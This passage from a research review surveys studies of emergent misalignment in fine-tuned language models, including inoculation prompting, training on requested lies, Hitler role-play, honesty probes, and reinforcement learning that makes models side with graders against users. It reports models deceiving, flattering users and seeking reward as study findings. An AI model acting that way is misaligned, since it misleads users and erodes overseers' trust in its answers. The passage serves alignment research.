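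Mixing in good examples had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat replies, which cut the rate under the coding prompt to 0.41%. Good examples can therefore remove most of the misalignment, but ordinary test questions may not detect what remains.

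### Requesting the bad behaviour during training

Two teams turned the effect of a request into a training method. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added to the training data a system prompt that asked for or described the unwanted behaviour, then removed it before testing the model. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model usually answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. Because the prompt had already asked for Spanish, the model did not learn to use it in general.

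Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code nearly eliminated emergent misalignment on the standard questions, although the models still wrote insecure code. The prompt also worked on two other training sets. One consisted of answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, with nothing harmful or deceptive. Training on these answers without the prompt had made a model misaligned, so emergent misalignment can't simply result from practice at deceiving people.

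Tan and colleagues think the request works by making the answers less surprising, as in the second row of the toy model. A prompt of similar length and style that didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, putting "You are Bob" in the training prompts kept the model from adopting Spanish generally. A matching prompt about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

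Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea and included an experiment on flattery. The researchers trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which users proposed correct answers to arithmetic problems and the assistant praised and confirmed them. Every confirmation was true, yet the model also learned to agree with wrong answers. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

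In general, the instructions that produced the most bad behaviour before training gave the best protection during it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, a Qwen 2 model never produced the bad behaviour when asked, but the instructions still protected it. This could fit the surprise explanation. An instruction might raise the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, which makes the answer far less surprising but still too rare to show up in a test.

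The protection has drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked, and one of the two also complied more with harmful requests in general. The other four showed no such increase, so training on requested misbehaviour doesn't reliably weaken a model's refusals.

Dubiński's team found that the requested behaviour could also appear under other system prompts. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" prompt, it gave misaligned answers even when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model did not give misaligned answers under that prompt.

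### Training on lies and on roles

The closest test of requested falsehoods uses a data set that Dubiński and colleagues call "Obvious Lies". A system prompt told models to answer trivia questions with obviously wrong answers and everything else truthfully and helpfully. The researchers kept 6,000 questions with confident wrong answers, discarded any answer that hinted it was deliberately wrong, and fine-tuned models on the rest with the same kind of prompt in place. As with the Stanford student, one party requests the falsehood and another may hear it without knowing about the request, because users can't usually see the system prompt.

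After training on its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the open questions when a new system prompt told it to answer trivia correctly. Under the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned. The table gives the rates under that prompt for different versions of the training data.

| Model | Wrong answers in the training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Its own | 11.6% |
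| GPT-4.1 | From Qwen3-32B | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From Qwen3-32B, generated without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | From Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

The prompt asked for falsehoods only about trivia, so the misaligned answers went well beyond the request. Qwen's answers did more harm to GPT-4.1 than its own did, presumably because a model predicts another model's wording less well than its own. But using its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B much. The written reasoning probably helped because it gave an innocent explanation for the false answers, such as that the user wanted a wrong answer.

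The open-ended questions test for bad conduct in general, not whether a model trained on requested lies will give a false answer to someone who sincerely asks for a fact. To test that, researchers could fine-tune three copies of a model on the same trivia questions, one with requested wrong answers, one with unrequested wrong answers and one with right answers. They would then ask each copy new factual questions with no system prompt. About 770 questions per copy would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false answers from 1% to 3%. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because results can vary widely between runs.

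In an experiment on role-play, the same researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary ones. The training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the trained model nearly always called itself Hitler under that prompt but hardly ever did without a system prompt. The behaviour sometimes spread to other prompts. "When roleplaying, be funny!" triggered it 90% of the time in some of these nine models and never in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could trigger it.

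Speaking in a role does not necessarily make a model treat the character's beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures and other people of the past. They then used a *probe*, a statistical tool that estimates from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. They applied it to claims the character would have believed, such as that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. On their scale, 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also presented such claims as the model's own statements and asked it whether it was sure.

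The table compares ordinary role-play training, which used 300 in-character answers, with two other methods. Character training also rewarded the model for preferring the character's answers and included descriptions of the model as that character. The last row shows a model with emergent misalignment, which the researchers tested on different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities.

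| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Defended the claim when challenged | Relied on the claim in later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary role-play training changed what the model said much more than what it represented as true, even though the system prompt for the character was still in place during the test. The prompt's presence also means that the researchers did not test whether the model would state the character's beliefs as facts when speaking as itself in a new conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may detect something related to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

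### Wrong answers to sincere questions

Training on false answers to sincere questions gives more direct evidence of dishonesty. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers about mathematics and medicine, and on secure or insecure code. They used a test that compares what a model says under pressure, for example while selling a harmful product, with what it says when asked neutrally. On one part of the test, the model's honesty score was 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on incorrect mathematics. The scores for medicine were 55.1 and 38.0. On another part, which asked for disinformation, training on incorrect mathematics had the opposite effect.

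Results on a second test, of deceptive behaviour, were also mixed. The model deceived in 34.5% of cases after training on seriously wrong medical advice, compared with 22.2% after training on good advice. But after training on seriously insecure code, it deceived in 26.8% of cases, almost the same as the original model (26.9%). Judging from the percentages, there were about 180 cases, so differences of less than about nine points could easily be chance.

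Hu and colleagues also report that adding just 1% of wrong medical answers to ordinary training data lowered Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score by 25% and Llama's by 8%, compared with the original models. On the test of deceptive behaviour, Llama deceived less often with 5% of wrong answers in its data than with none (21.1% against 25.7%), but this difference could again be due to chance. A small proportion of unrequested falsehoods can therefore do considerable harm to some models, but the 1% result should not serve as a general threshold.

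Training can also target character directly. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to be narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies in a task, compared with 1.03 for the original models. The task resembles the honesty games used with people more closely than questions about making a quick buck do. But the models had learned an antisocial personality, which is quite different from learning to write a false advert on request.

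### When training rewards the answer

Fine-tuning on examples copies whatever the examples contain. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn higher scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour grows under one common method:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those answers score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Δθ is the increase in the behaviour's log weight from one batch of answers. For the same Ā, the log weight of a behaviour that appears in 10% of answers therefore grows ten times as fast as that of one that appears in 1%.

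If graders reward a model for writing false adverts on request but penalise it for lying to sincere users, it should write more of the adverts and tell fewer of the lies. But graders may fail to notice the lies, or may like them, which is presumably what happened when the Llama models learned to satisfy users with positive claims.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general account of which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what earns reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. By the same reasoning, a model that learns to write adverts, villains and debating speeches together might learn a single strategy for all of them. Learning to write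 whatever scores well would also affect its sincere answers, whereas learning to write what the user has openly asked for would not.

Evidence is divided on whether real models learn the second strategy. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that, in one training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions sided with their grader against users more than earlier versions did. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such increase. Neither experiment trained a model on requested falsehoods.

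### Do people and models change for the same reasons?

Some of the results in people and language models match. Students who slanted a description of someone because they were paid or told to did not remember that person differently, and models trained on requested misbehaviour mostly behaved well when nobody requested it. People who took on a false biography and defended it did not come to believe it, and role-play training barely changed the probe results.

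Other results differ between models and people. In the 39 laboratories, being able to blame an instruction did not protect students' opinions, so models fit the older theory of dissonance better than these students do. Writing about tuition fees changed students' opinions of tuition fees, but no experiment on people has found anything like emergent misalignment, where the effects spread to unrelated behaviour.

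Human psychology also predicts poorly how training a model on one trait affects its other traits. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project that trained models to show more or less of 24 traits and measured how each change affected the others. A set of predictions based on human psychology correlated at 0.30 with the results, when the highest possible score was 0.85. These predictions came first in one version of the scoring, but even the weakest entries scored 0.19.

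Some causes of spread in models have no obvious human equivalent. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigates why Google's Gemini kept certain faults, such as confusion about the date, after researchers had filtered out the training examples that showed them. For some sets of prompts, removing the prompts did not fix the fault, but having a different model write the answers did. The fault had come from the model that wrote the original answers, even though those answers didn't visibly contain it.

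The best candidate for a cause shared by people and models is the way people explain behaviour. In Bem's study, outside observers took a man's praise of a dull task less seriously if he had been well paid to give it. Models learn from human writing, which is full of such judgements. A model may therefore associate unrequested insecure code with a malicious author, and the same code when requested with a helpful one. If so, the results in models would match those in people because models have learned how people judge character, not because models feel discomfort or grow used to lying.

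Surprise could produce the same results without any judgement of character. Putting the excuse after the bad answer in the training text could separate the two explanations. For example, the user could thank the model afterwards for the deliberately flawed code. A model predicts text from left to right, so a later excuse can't make the earlier answer less surprising. If the later excuse still limited the spread, surprise alone could not explain the result. Later information does matter to people, as the feedback about Armin did in Cologne.
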